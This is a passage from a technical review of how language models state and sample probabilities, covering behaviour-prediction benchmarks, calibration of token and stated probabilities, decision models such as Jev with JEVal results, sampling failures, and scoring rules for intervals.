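*BehaviorBench* measures these differences but doesn't test what causes them. GPT-4.1 is the only one of the four that isn't a reasoning model, so it differs from GPT-5.4 in its use of reasoning as well as in its age and training. Hu and colleagues suggested that reasoning makes predictions too rational, and some of the results are consistent with this.

The best evidence comes from the Beauty Contest, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everybody expects the others to reason perfectly, the only sensible guess is 0. Real players guess higher, so winning requires a realistic view of other people. In a separate test, the models played to win against recorded human players and saw the group's average from each earlier round. GPT-4.1 won 17% of its sessions, GPT-5.4 8%, Terra 11% and Sol 10%.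 The prompt's wording explains this drop less easily than the spike in Bomb Risk, because the best move here depends on predicting people correctly. The error in predicting individual guesses from other games also rose, from 20.2 for GPT-4.1 to 25.9 for GPT-5.4 and 30.4 for Terra.

Still, newer models don't always predict behaviour worse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the lowest next-round error of all 20 models, at 17.7, compared with 19.3 for Opus 4.6. It also won 16% of its Beauty Contest sessions. GPT-4.1 gave a single answer in the Dictator game without reasoning. Running one model with and without reasoning would separate the explanations better than comparing GPT generations.

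### Models trained on behaviour

Centaur had an EMD of 16.9 on opening moves, much better than any GPT model. But DeepSeek V3.2, a general model, had the same score. A small Llama model from the Socrates family, trained on social-science survey data, did slightly better at 16.3, even with a penalty for a game in which it gave no usable answer. Centaur's advantage over the GPT models shrank when the models had information about the player. Its EMD when predicting from other games was 13.9, close to Sol's 13.4, and in the next-round task it did worse than GPT-4.1 on both measures.

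The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B on 649,394 examples from games, a personality survey and published research. This improved the distribution scores by 46 to 63% and the individual scores by only 4 to 12%. An earlier version of the paper, which used a somewhat larger training set, has results for each game. In that version, the researchers call the two models Be.FM-1.5, after an earlier open model that Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned on behavioural data in *Be.FM*. The table compares the larger one with the Llama model it started from.

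| Task | Llama-3.3-70B | After fine-tuning | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening move, EMD | 24.2 | 8.9 | 27.5 |
| Next round, EMD | 15.3 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Next round, error | 27.0 | 18.0 | 18.1 |
| From other games, EMD | 14.9 | 6.5 | 16.3 |
| From other games, error | 26.4 | 27.8 | 27.1 |

Fine-tuning gave this model much better distributions than GPT-4.1's, but it was no better at predicting what a particular person would do.

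The gains on opening moves are also less impressive because the training data contained tens of thousands of opening moves by other MobLab users in almost all of the same games. Using the share of each move in that data as the forecast should give an EMD not far from the noise level of 2.0, so 8.9 is a poor result for a model trained on it.

Push/Pull is a fairer test because the researchers left it out of the training data. The larger model's EMD fell from 45.3 to 23.1 on opening moves, from 12.8 to 3.1 in the next-round task, and from 18.7 to 10.8 when it predicted from other games. The smaller model also improved on opening moves and when predicting from other games, but its EMD in the next-round task rose from 4.0 to 15.5. Some of what the models learned carries over to a new game, but not reliably.

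Fine-tuning reduced the smaller model's accuracy on questions from the International Economics Olympiad from 73.9% to 53.3%. About four fifths of the loss was on questions that the original model had answered by working through the steps. The fine-tuned version wrote an average of 1.3 tokens per answer, compared with 447 for the original.

### Personality questionnaires

The survey tasks use a personality test in which people rate 50 statements about themselves from 1 to 5. The results show the same split between predicting individuals and predicting distributions, even though the test involves no payoffs. Each cell gives the share of individual answers predicted correctly, then the EMD in scale points.

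| What the model knows about the person | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 29.2% / 0.79 | 29.6% / 0.90 | 30.7% / 0.90 | 32.4% / 0.88 | 24.7% / 0.43 |
| Answers to earlier statements | 39.0% / 0.48 | 42.4% / 0.46 | 41.0% / 0.48 | 43.1% / 0.46 | 33.1% / 0.48 |
| All 49 other answers | 46.4% / 0.38 | 47.3% / 0.38 | 47.3% / 0.40 | 48.0% / 0.40 | 36.1% / 0.49 |

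Sol predicted more individual answers correctly than GPT-4.1 in all three tasks, but its distributions were worse in two of them. Centaur produced the best distribution when given only demographics, although it got barely more answers right than the 20% expected from random guessing. The GPT models' distributions improved greatly when they saw more of a person's answers. Part of this improvement requires no insight into the population as a whole, because a model that responds to each person's other answers will make more varied predictions.

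Across the nine game and personality tasks with a distribution score, the standard deviation of GPT-4.1's predictions averaged 62% of the human level, and Sol's averaged 63%. Sol's average predictions were 0.46 human standard deviations from the human average, compared with 0.38 for GPT-4.1.

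## Questions with a right answer: from token probabilities to decision models

When a question has one right answer, the main test of a model's probabilities is calibration. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters that had not yet been trained as assistants. They labeled the answer options with letters and measured the token probability of each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, and calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt.

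Lettered options avoid the problem of paraphrases that Lin and colleagues described, because the model no longer splits probability between "Washington" and "George Washington". But when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got much worse, and even the largest model put too little probability on that option.

They also tried models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that human raters prefer. These models were badly calibrated because RLHF had made their probabilities too extreme. OpenAI found the same effect in GPT-4. On part of the MMLU knowledge test, the model's ECE rose from 0.007 before RLHF to 0.074 afterwards (figures cited in Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026, *JEV versus LLMs*).

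### Temperature scaling

Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the damage with a single number. Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$q'_k = \frac{q_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 81, 9, 9 and 1%. With $T = 2$, the formula takes their square roots, which are 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 1.6, gives new probabilities of about 56, 19, 19 and 6%. Temperatures above 1 flatten a distribution and temperatures below 1 sharpen it. The order of the options never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

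Researchers usually choose $T$ by taking some questions with known answers and finding the value that makes those answers most probable. Kadavath and colleagues used $T = 2.5$ on three different tests. That value would reduce the 81% in the example to 50%.

The formula also works on probabilities that a model has written out if you take their logarithms first, as Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*. Standard temperature-scaling code expects a model's raw scores, which it exponentiates to get probabilities. Given stated probabilities of 99% and 1%, it turns them into 73% and 27% before the temperature has any effect.

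### Asking for confidence instead

Many companies didn't give users token probabilities, so Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested whether RLHF models could state their confidence instead. They asked open questions from three datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). They also asked each question ten times and used the frequency of the most common answer as a substitute for the model's own answer probabilities. The table gives GPT-4's ECE.

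| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency in ten answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated, with one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated, with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

In the last row, the model listed four possible answers with a probability for each, and the researchers scored the most probable one. On the two harder datasets, most of the improvement came from making the model consider alternatives. Stating a confidence for a single guess helped less and made Claude 1 slightly worse on both datasets. Prompting GPT-3.5 to reason before answering didn't help.

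The better numbers were not always more informative. After temperature scaling, GPT-4's Brier score on SciQ was 0.186 with repeated answers and 0.185 with four stated guesses, and on TriviaQA the repeated answers did slightly better. A user with some labelled questions could therefore have done about as well with either method on those two datasets. On TruthfulQA, the stated guesses did better, scoring 0.245 compared with 0.362 for repeated answers.

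### Models that return only probabilities

In September 2026 the company TypeSafe released Jev, a model that generates no text. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) presents it as the first "System One" model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. Others call such systems decision models.

A program sends Jev a piece of text, called the state, and one or more typed questions. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes three types. A Choice question lists up to 255 options, a Score question lists two to ten levels of a scale, and a Noul question has a yes-or-no answer. For example, if the state is a customer's email and a Choice question lists three departments that could receive it, Jev returns a probability for each department.

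A user can ask a language model for the same numbers in JSON, but the model needs a separate pass for each token it writes. As with any stated distribution, the numbers may differ from the model's token probabilities or fail to sum to 1.

TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's architecture, but the researchers behind *General Decision Models* explain how their own decision model, SII-Decision, gets its probabilities. The prompt lists the options as (A), (B) and so on, and ends where the letter should follow. At that point the model has computed a vector $h$ from everything it has read, and it has a stored vector $w_y$ for the label of each option $y$. The probabilities are

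$$p(y) = \frac{\exp(w_y \cdot h)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(w_{y'} \cdot h)}$$

where the sum includes only the labels of valid options. A single pass gives the whole distribution, which is always complete and sums to 1. Almeida writes that Jev "can't hallucinate", but the guarantee covers only the form of the answer. Jev cannot return a department that the user didn't list, but it can still give 99% to the wrong one.

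Researchers have long read these same rescaled token probabilities from ordinary models, so a decision model differs mainly in its training. To make SII-Decision, its developers had Qwen3.8-27B reason about each of 39,279 questions twice, read off its option probabilities at the end of each chain of reasoning, and averaged the two sets. They then trained the same model to give that average without reasoning first. The training used no correct answers. TypeSafe calls its own method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but hasn't published the reward or the data.

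Training isn't strictly necessary. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes a decision model built on unchanged language models. It corrects for their preference for certain labels and positions, then applies temperature scaling. Larger companies, including Microsoft, have also entered the market (Smith, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*).

### JEVal: accuracy and calibration compared

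In October 2026, *General Decision Models* also introduced JEVal, a benchmark of 11,257 questions from 36 datasets. About five sixths of the questions are in English and the rest are in Chinese, with topics ranging from law and medicine to choosing a software tool. The researchers tested 25 configurations, counting a model with and without reasoning as two. The language models wrote out their probabilities, so the results compare stated distributions with probabilities read directly from a model.

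The table covers the 10,938 questions that ask for a choice or a yes or no. The Brier score is the version that runs from 0 to 2. An even split over five options, the median number in JEVal's choice questions, would score 0.80. (Accuracy counts unusable answers as wrong, while the other two measures leave them out.)

| Configuration | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision models** | | | |
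| SII-Decision-27B | 79.2% | 0.015 | 0.279 |
| Jev | 78.4% | 0.053 | 0.287 |
| Kev-27B | 77.2% | 0.036 | 0.304 |
| Intern-Decision-4B | 70.7% | 0.015 | 0.399 |
| Kev-0.8B | 49.6% | 0.043 | 0.617 |
| **Language models without reasoning** | | | |
| GPT-6-Luna | 80.9% | 0.116 | 0.297 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 79.9% | 0.131 | 0.322 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.8% | 0.170 | 0.446 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 0.192 | 0.494 |
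| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.4% | 0.253 | 0.781 |
| **Language models with reasoning** | | | |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 80.4% | 0.078 | 0.316 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.7% | 0.145 | 0.382 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.5% | 0.101 | 0.319 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 70.7% | 0.172 | 0.489 |

GPT-6-Luna was the most accurate of the 25, but its ECE was twice Jev's and nearly eight times that of SII-Decision-27B. The three models' Brier scores are much closer together because they also depend on accuracy, which is higher for Luna. A simple correction, shifting Luna's confidence in each bin to match its accuracy there, would lower its Brier score by at least the square of its ECE, or 0.013. That would bring it to about 0.28, level with the two decision models, so Luna's probabilities seem to contain about as much information as theirs.

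SII-Decision's developers also created JEVal. They trained SII-Decision on questions from public datasets in many of the fields JEVal covers, which may have helped it, although the training used no correct answers.

The language models' poor calibration is probably due in large part to how they gave their probabilities. Deußer and colleagues sent identical requests to Jev and to Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, and read Qwen's token probabilities instead of asking it to write numbers. Averaged over 33 datasets, Jev's ECE was 0.074 and Qwen's was 0.075. On JEVal, where Qwen stated its probabilities, its ECE was three times Jev's. The two benchmarks contain different questions, but these results suggest that this model's token probabilities are better calibrated than its stated ones. Tian and colleagues found the opposite for most models in 2023.

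Some recent models have poorly calibrated token probabilities. On Deußer and colleagues' Choice questions, Google's small Gemma-4-E4B gave its top option an average probability of 94% but was right 73% of the time. Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated seven political-science studies and found that Jev was better calibrated than GPT-6 Luna's token probabilities on all eight tasks they compared. It was not consistently better calibrated than Qwen3.8-27B's. When the models judged which of two parties was further to the right, 74% of Luna's probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 16% of Qwen's.

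### Why reasoning lowers the error

Reasoning lowered the ECE of all three models that JEVal tested with and without it: Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This could be because they answered more questions correctly, rather than because they judged their own uncertainty better. If a model always states 90% confidence, its ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.10 when its accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points and its ECE fell by 6.9, so the additional right answers could account for most of the improvement. For the other two models, accuracy rose by more than ECE fell, so the additional right answers could account for all of it.

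The way developers train reasoning models can make calibration worse. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the usual reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. The paper instead has the model state its confidence after reasoning and adds the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, to the reward. This improved accuracy and calibration.

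### How a weak model can be well calibrated

Kev-0.8B, a decision model with 0.8 billion parameters, answered only half of JEVal's questions correctly, but its ECE of 0.043 was better than Jev's. A model that gives every answer 50% confidence and gets half of them right has an ECE of 0, like the forecaster who predicted a 30% chance of rain every day. Kev-0.8B's weaker performance shows in its Brier score of 0.617, which was more than twice Jev's.

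The difference matters to anyone who wants software to act on the confident answers and pass the rest to a person. On Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' queries in 77 categories, Deußer and colleagues found that Jev was right 79.7% of the time overall and 96.3% on the half of the queries where it was most confident. If a model always gave 50%, users couldn't pick out that half by its confidence, even if its ECE were good.

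JEVal's ECE also covers only the option a model returns, not the rest of the distribution. On problems where the exact odds can be calculated, Jev greatly overstates the probability of its top option.

### Calibrated on whose data?

*Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) objects that no model can give calibrated probabilities to every user, because calibration depends on the mix of cases as well as on the model. Molas gives the example of two companies that define spam the same way but receive different email. Jev returns the same probability for the same message at both.

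The error can be large. Suppose a model is calibrated for a company where half of all email is spam, and it gives a certain kind of message a 70% chance of being spam. This kind of message is therefore 7/3 times as common in spam as in legitimate email. At a second company, only 10% of email is spam, but the spam looks like the first company's spam and the legitimate email looks like its legitimate email. The odds that this kind of message is spam are now 7/3 × 1/9, or about 0.26. That is a probability of 21%, but a model given only the message will still return 70%.

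The objection applies to every classifier, including the models that Kadavath and colleagues tested. A user could try to get around it by stating in the prompt what share of messages is spam, but this would work only if the model uses that number properly.

Results from real datasets support Molas. Across Deußer and colleagues' Choice questions, Jev's ECE was 0.028, but for individual datasets it ranged from 0.003 for identifying languages to 0.279 for naming the emotion in a short text. The emotion labels come from hashtags and are often wrong, and a model has no information about this in advance. When the researchers asked yes-or-no questions about many labels at once, most of them rare, Jev gave yes an average probability of 21%, but yes was the right answer only 4% of the time.

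The direction of the error can also change between datasets. Wang and colleagues found that probabilities written by Claude 3 Sonnet needed a temperature of 0.64 on film reviews, where the model was underconfident, and 1.67 on commands to a voice assistant, where it was overconfident. Opposite errors can cancel out in a benchmark that pools many datasets. If a model is right on 60% of its 70%-confident answers in one dataset and on 80% in another of the same size, the pooled ECE is 0. SII-Decision-27B's score of 0.015 is therefore an average over JEVal's mix of datasets, and its error on any one of them may be much larger.

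Public benchmarks can also make a model look better than it would on new data. Jev correctly answered 94% of the questions in MMLU's calculation-heavy subjects and 91% of the others, although both open models did worse on the calculation-heavy subjects. Deußer and colleagues think Jev's training most likely included MMLU questions. High confidence is justified on questions a model has already seen, but it is a poor guide to calibration on new ones.

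Molas also offers a practical answer to his own objection. A few hundred labelled examples from a user's own data can be enough for Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

The number $a$ stretches or compresses the probabilities, as a temperature does, and $b$ moves them all up or down. In the spam example, $a = 1$ and $b = \log(1/9) \approx -2.2$ turn 70% into the correct 21%. Temperature scaling alone could not do this, because with two options it never moves a probability across 50%.

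The labelled examples must come from the same mix of cases as the later data, and the user needs new ones if the mix changes. Labelled examples also can't make up for knowledge the model lacks. Deußer and colleagues used 1,000 per dataset for a related purpose, choosing the probability above which Jev's answer should count as yes. They scored the results by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model flags the wrong items or misses the right ones. On unfair clauses in online terms of service, F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.75. On German contract clauses that might be legally void, it stayed at 0.20, because Jev couldn't separate void clauses from valid ones well enough for any threshold to help.

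Users would also need such a correction for search results. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) compared models' probabilities that documents are relevant to a query with human assessors' judgments. None of the models, including Jev and the decision models from Cloudflare and Perplexity, was calibrated without adjustment. Even so, Jev's probabilities were good enough for deciding how many results to keep. A cut-off calculated from them alone gave an F1 of 0.638, compared with 0.630 for a threshold tuned on labelled data and 0.506 for always keeping ten results.

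## Coins, dice and urns: stating the odds and acting on them

On exam questions, it takes many answers to check whether a model's 70% is right. If a prompt states that a bag holds 70 red marbles and 30 blue ones, one answer is enough, because the chance of drawing red is exactly 70%. Small survey samples and mislabelled data can't distort that figure, and a model gains little from remembering published results. A researcher can also ask for the same distribution by having the model either state the odds or draw a marble, and the two methods give very different results.

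### An urn and a clue

Suppose a bag holds 100 tickets, 40 labeled A, 30 B, 20 C and 10 D, and someone draws one without showing it. The prior probabilities of the labels are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

Now suppose some tickets also have a star: 10% of the A tickets, 50% of the B tickets, 60% of the C tickets and 90% of the D tickets. If the drawn ticket has a star, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities, called posterior probabilities. It multiplies each prior probability $\pi_k$ by the chance $\ell_k$ of a star on a ticket with that label, then rescales the products to sum to 1:

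$$P(k \mid \text{star}) = \frac{\pi_k\,\ell_k}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\ell_j}$$

| Label | Prior | Chance of a star | Product | If there is a star | If there is no star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 0.04 | 10% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 0.15 | 37.5% | 25% |
| C | 20% | 60% | 0.12 | 30% | 13.3% |
| D | 10% | 90% | 0.09 | 22.5% | 1.7% |

The products add up to 0.40, so B's probability after a star is 0.15/0.40, or 37.5%. B is now the best guess, but it is still more likely to be wrong than right. A model that answers "B" with 90% confidence has picked the best label but greatly overstated its probability.

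### Stating the odds

*General Decision Models* includes 200 problems of this kind. In 100 of them, nobody has checked the clue, so the right answer is the prior. The prompt still lists the clue's probabilities, which the model has to ignore. In the other 100, the clue is known to be present or absent. The table shows how often each configuration chose the most likely label and its average TVD from the true distribution (calculated from the published errors per option).

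| Configuration | Best label, no clue | TVD, no clue | Best label, with clue | TVD, with clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 100% | 0.54 | 67% | 0.36 |
| **Without reasoning** | | | | |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 48% | 0.26 | 38% | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66% | 0.13 | 43% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 98% | 0.04 | 46% | 0.20 |
| **With reasoning** | | | | |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81% | 0.01 | 82% | 0.01 |
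| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 0.00 | 93% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 0.00 | 100% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97% | 0.00 | 99% | 0.00 |

Models that reasoned first stated almost exactly the right probabilities. On SimBench, reasoning hardly helped models predict people's answers, but here it lets a model write out the multiplications and divisions in Bayes' rule. (The TVDs leave out unusable answers, while the accuracies count a missing choice as wrong. This probably explains how Qwen3.5-4B could be nearly exact and still score only about 80%.)

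When given no clue, Jev always picked the most likely label but gave it an average probability of 89.35%, when the right figure was 35.60%. Giving every label 25% would have missed that figure by only 10.6 points, compared with Jev's 53.75. Qwen3.8-27B came close to the right probabilities without reasoning, so a lack of reasoning doesn't explain Jev's error.

The prompts may explain part of the difference. Jev's prompt asked which label was on the ticket and told it to report each label's probability. The language models' prompt also warned them not to give the probability that a label is the most likely one. If Jev's 89% is its confidence that it chose the best option, the figure is slightly too low, since Jev did so every time. But a user who reads it as the chance of drawing that label will be badly misled.

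### Drawing the marble

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the odds in a prompt carry over to token probabilities. In its main dataset, someone draws a marble blindly from a bag with, for example, 17 red and 99 blue marbles, and the model has to name the marble's colour. The researchers made 165,000 problems by varying the numbers, the colours and their order, and tested 12 models. They told the instruction-tuned models to match their probabilities to the numbers. Always naming the likelier colour would go against that instruction, although always naming the likelier side is the right strategy for predicting Wagner and Abend's biased coin.

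For a problem with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%. Its average error over all the marble problems works out at about 28 percentage points. Giving the more common colour 100% every time would have led to an average error of 33 points. A fixed guess of 70% would have reduced that to 11 points, a lower error than any of the 12 models had.

The order of the colours also affected GPT-4o-mini's answers. When a problem listed purple first, the model favoured purple for all 100 pairs of numbers, including those with more white marbles. When white came first, it usually favoured the more common colour.

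Lovering and colleagues also report that errors depend on how often the two numbers appear in a large body of text. A larger difference in frequency went with larger errors in models without instruction tuning (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.71 on the marble problems) and with smaller errors in the GPT models (−0.40 to −0.61). Frequency may not be the cause, because small numbers are generally more common in text, so a large difference in frequency often means lopsided odds. A model that puts nearly all the probability on the more common colour is almost right when the odds are 99 to 1 and very wrong when they are even. A model with flatter probabilities makes larger errors when the odds are lopsided.

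Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, used an even simpler task. They asked eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, to answer "1" with probability $p$ and "0" otherwise, and made 100 separate calls for each value of $p$. All eight almost never answered "1" when $p$ was below one half and almost always did when it was above. When $p$ was 45%, Gemini answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls. Raising its temperature from 1 to 2, the maximum, made essentially no difference.

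This rule overrode strong preferences for particular words. When the odds were equal, Gemini chose "sun" over "moon" 98% of the time, but when the prompt lowered the probability of "sun" to 49%, Gemini never chose it. With three options, the pattern was less regular and differed between models.

In another prompt, a piece of genetic material matches genes A and B equally well, and the model must assign it to one of them so that the final counts reflect how active each gene is. So far, 1,000 pieces have matched only A and 1,500 only B, so the model should choose A 40% of the time. All five models tested worked this percentage out in their reasoning but almost always answered B. If a laboratory assigned another 1,000 ambiguous pieces this way, A's share of the total would fall from 40% to 29%.

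### Why a higher temperature doesn't help

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, compared GPT-4o's ability to state a distribution with its ability to draw from it. They specified five distributions, such as 70% A and 30% B, and made 200 calls for each. The average TVD ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 across eight prompts for drawing a single answer, but was 0.03 when the model described the distribution instead.

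Describing the distribution was easy, because GPT-4o only had to repeat the probabilities in the prompt. The ticket problems are better evidence that models can work out a distribution. But the experiment does show that GPT-4o's poor draws didn't come from misunderstanding the prompt.

Having the model follow a sampling procedure step by step didn't solve the problem, because the procedure needs a random number and the numbers the model generates aren't random. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls.

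Temperature has so little effect because the token probabilities are so uneven. For some targets, the top answer was more than a million times as probable as the next one. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of that ratio, which still leaves odds of over 1,000 to 1. Bringing the odds down to 70 to 30 would take a temperature of about 17.

Training after pretraining makes the problem worse. OLMo 2's TVD rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Yang and Zhang suspect that this reinforcement learning, which rewards one correct answer, causes or amplifies the failure. It can't be the only cause, because Mistral-7B's TVD rose from 0.20 to 0.45 with instruction tuning that, according to Jang and colleagues, included no reinforcement learning.

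### Several draws in one reply

Models come closer to the requested odds when they give several answers in one reply. Yang and Zhang measured this with a score that is 0 when the answers follow the requested probabilities and 1 when they switch abruptly from one option to the other as the requested probability passes one half. Gemini scored 0.50 when the researchers averaged over two answers per reply, 0.25 with three and 0.14 with ten.

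The improvement comes from self-correction. Gemini's first answer was as predictable as before, but at 49% its second was nearly always "1", offsetting the "0" it had just written. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) also attributes the better results of batches to such corrections, which disappear when each draw is a separate call.

Corrected draws vary too little from one reply to the next. If each of the ten answers in a reply independently had a 15% chance of being "1", about 20% of replies would contain no "1" and 46% would contain two or more. Most of the models Yang and Zhang tested wrote exactly one "1" in the great majority of replies, while Qwen 3 wrote none in 98.8% of them. A list of answers, like the 30 that Meister and colleagues requested for each opinion question, can therefore have roughly the right shares without varying as the answers of 30 independent people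 would.

### Training models to sample

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters to draw random numbers. Each prompt named one of 24 families of distributions, such as the normal, and gave its parameters. They kept another 12 families for testing.

The researchers compared two kinds of training target. A soft target gives the correct probability of every possible next token. Suppose a model should draw a whole number from 1 to 12, each equally likely, and writes one digit per token. Four of the twelve numbers begin with 1, so the first token should be "1" with probability 1/3. After that "1", the model should stop with probability 1/4 and write 0, 1 or 2 with probability 1/4 each. A hard target is a single number drawn from the right distribution. It carries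 less information, so the model needs many draws for each prompt and about ten times as many training steps as with soft targets.

Both methods reduced the typical error by a factor of two to four, both on held-out families and on familiar families with new parameters. After the same number of training steps, their results were statistically indistinguishable. Some held-out families, such as a normal distribution with its ends cut off, closely resembled the training data, while others, such as a distribution with four peaks, did not.

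The training also affected requests without a stated distribution, such as naming a random city. Training with soft targets raised the share of distinct answers from Gemma-3-27B from 6% to 40%. The share rose for nine of the 12 models but fell from 53% to 18% for the smaller Llama model.

Both methods often weakened other abilities. With each method, average scores on five short tests of knowledge and reasoning fell for nine of the 12 models and rose for three of the larger ones. GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 0.46 to 0.33 with soft targets. Each test has only 100 questions, so small changes mean little, but arithmetic reasoning got clearly worse. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning makes models less likely to work through a problem.

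A different reward may reduce this cost. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B by reinforcement learning on groups of 64 answers to the same prompt. The reward for an answer $x$ is

$$2\,(q(x) - \hat{p}(x))$$

where $q(x)$ is the requested probability and $\hat{p}(x)$ is the share of the other 63 answers that are also $x$. If red should come up 30% of the time but 42 of the other 63 answers are red, another red answer gets −0.73. Giving the whole group one score wouldn't work, because this method of training learns only from differences between answers in a group.

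The median TVD beyond unavoidable sampling noise fell from 0.59 to 0.38 on families the model hadn't seen, and the MMLU score stayed the same. Training directly on the correct probabilities gave 0.41 and lowered the MMLU score by 10 points. In a separate run on urn problems and opinion questions, the reward reduced the error by 80 to 92% on new prompts of the same kinds and lowered the MMLU score by 2 points.

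### What this means for elicitation

Even if a model answers "red" a hundred times in a row, it may well state the correct odds when asked for them. This is one reason repeated sampling is a poor stand-in for human disagreement.

A correct stated distribution is also no evidence that the model will act on it in a simulation or a game. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) treats a mismatch between stated odds and behavior as a form of miscalibration separate from overconfidence about facts.

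For simulations, Meister and colleagues suggest using a random-number generator, which costs less than a specially trained model and gives exact results when the distribution is known. Yang and Zhang found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 also produced the right odds when explicitly told to use code. Training is more useful for requests like naming a random city, where nobody can list the valid answers in advance.

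Stated distributions need checking too, especially those from small models. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B could name the type of distribution and its parameters for at least 90% of the targets in five of six families. But when it wrote out the probabilities, the median TVD was 0.71, no better than for its draws. A few urn problems could quickly expose this weakness, although a model that passes them may still be unable to estimate how people will answer a survey.

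## Unknown quantities: means, standard deviations and intervals

Most numbers that people want a model to estimate, such as the share of some group with high blood pressure, have a true value that the model may not know, whereas a prompt can state everything needed to work out the odds for an urn. The model can express its uncertainty as a mean and a standard deviation, for example 25% and 3 percentage points. It can also give quantiles, which are values that the truth should fall below with a given probability, or an interval. For a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation, the 5% and 95% quantiles are about 20% and 30%, which are the ends of the 90% interval.

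The standard deviation here measures uncertainty about a single number, whereas in the moral scenarios it measured how much people's ratings differed. It would be 0 for a model that put all its probability on the correct number.

### Scoring quantiles and intervals

The pinball loss scores one quantile. If a model gives the value $q$ for the quantile at level $\tau$ and the truth is $y$, the loss is

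$$\max\big(\tau(y-q),\ (1-\tau)(q-y)\big)$$

At the 95% level, a value that is too low is penalized 19 times as much per unit of error as one that is too high, so a forecaster does best by setting the value high enough that the truth rarely exceeds it.

The Winkler score is the interval score that Gneiting and Raftery recommend. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the truth with probability $1-\alpha$, it is

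$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance from } y \text{ to the interval})$$

For the 90% interval from 20 to 30, $2/\alpha$ is 20. If the truth is 27, the score is the width, 10. If the truth is 34, the score is 10 + 20 × 4 = 90. The pinball losses for the two ends are 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 and 0.95 × 4 = 3.8, and 20 times their sum is also 90. Raising the upper end by one point always adds 1 to the score and subtracts 20 when the truth lies beyond it. This lowers the expected score as long as the truth has more than a 5% chance of being there, so an honest interval gets the best expected score.

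Researchers often score a whole distribution with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels from 0 to 1. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

### How many observations is a model's estimate worth?

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked models for 178 statistics about jobs, company finance and health. The researchers calculated most of these for groups defined by up to three randomly chosen conditions. One example is the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have high cholesterol. Few such figures are likely to have appeared in training data, but a model could estimate them from related knowledge. The model chose a normal, log-normal or Beta distribution (Beta suits proportions because it runs from 0 to 1) and gave its parameters.

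The researchers compared each model with an estimate based on five random observations from the group, such as five patients. The table gives the model's CRPS divided by the estimate's CRPS, so a value below 1 means the model did better.

| Model | Health | Jobs | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.17 | 2.42 | 1.01 |
| o3-mini | 1.35 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.65 | 2.50 | 1.04 |
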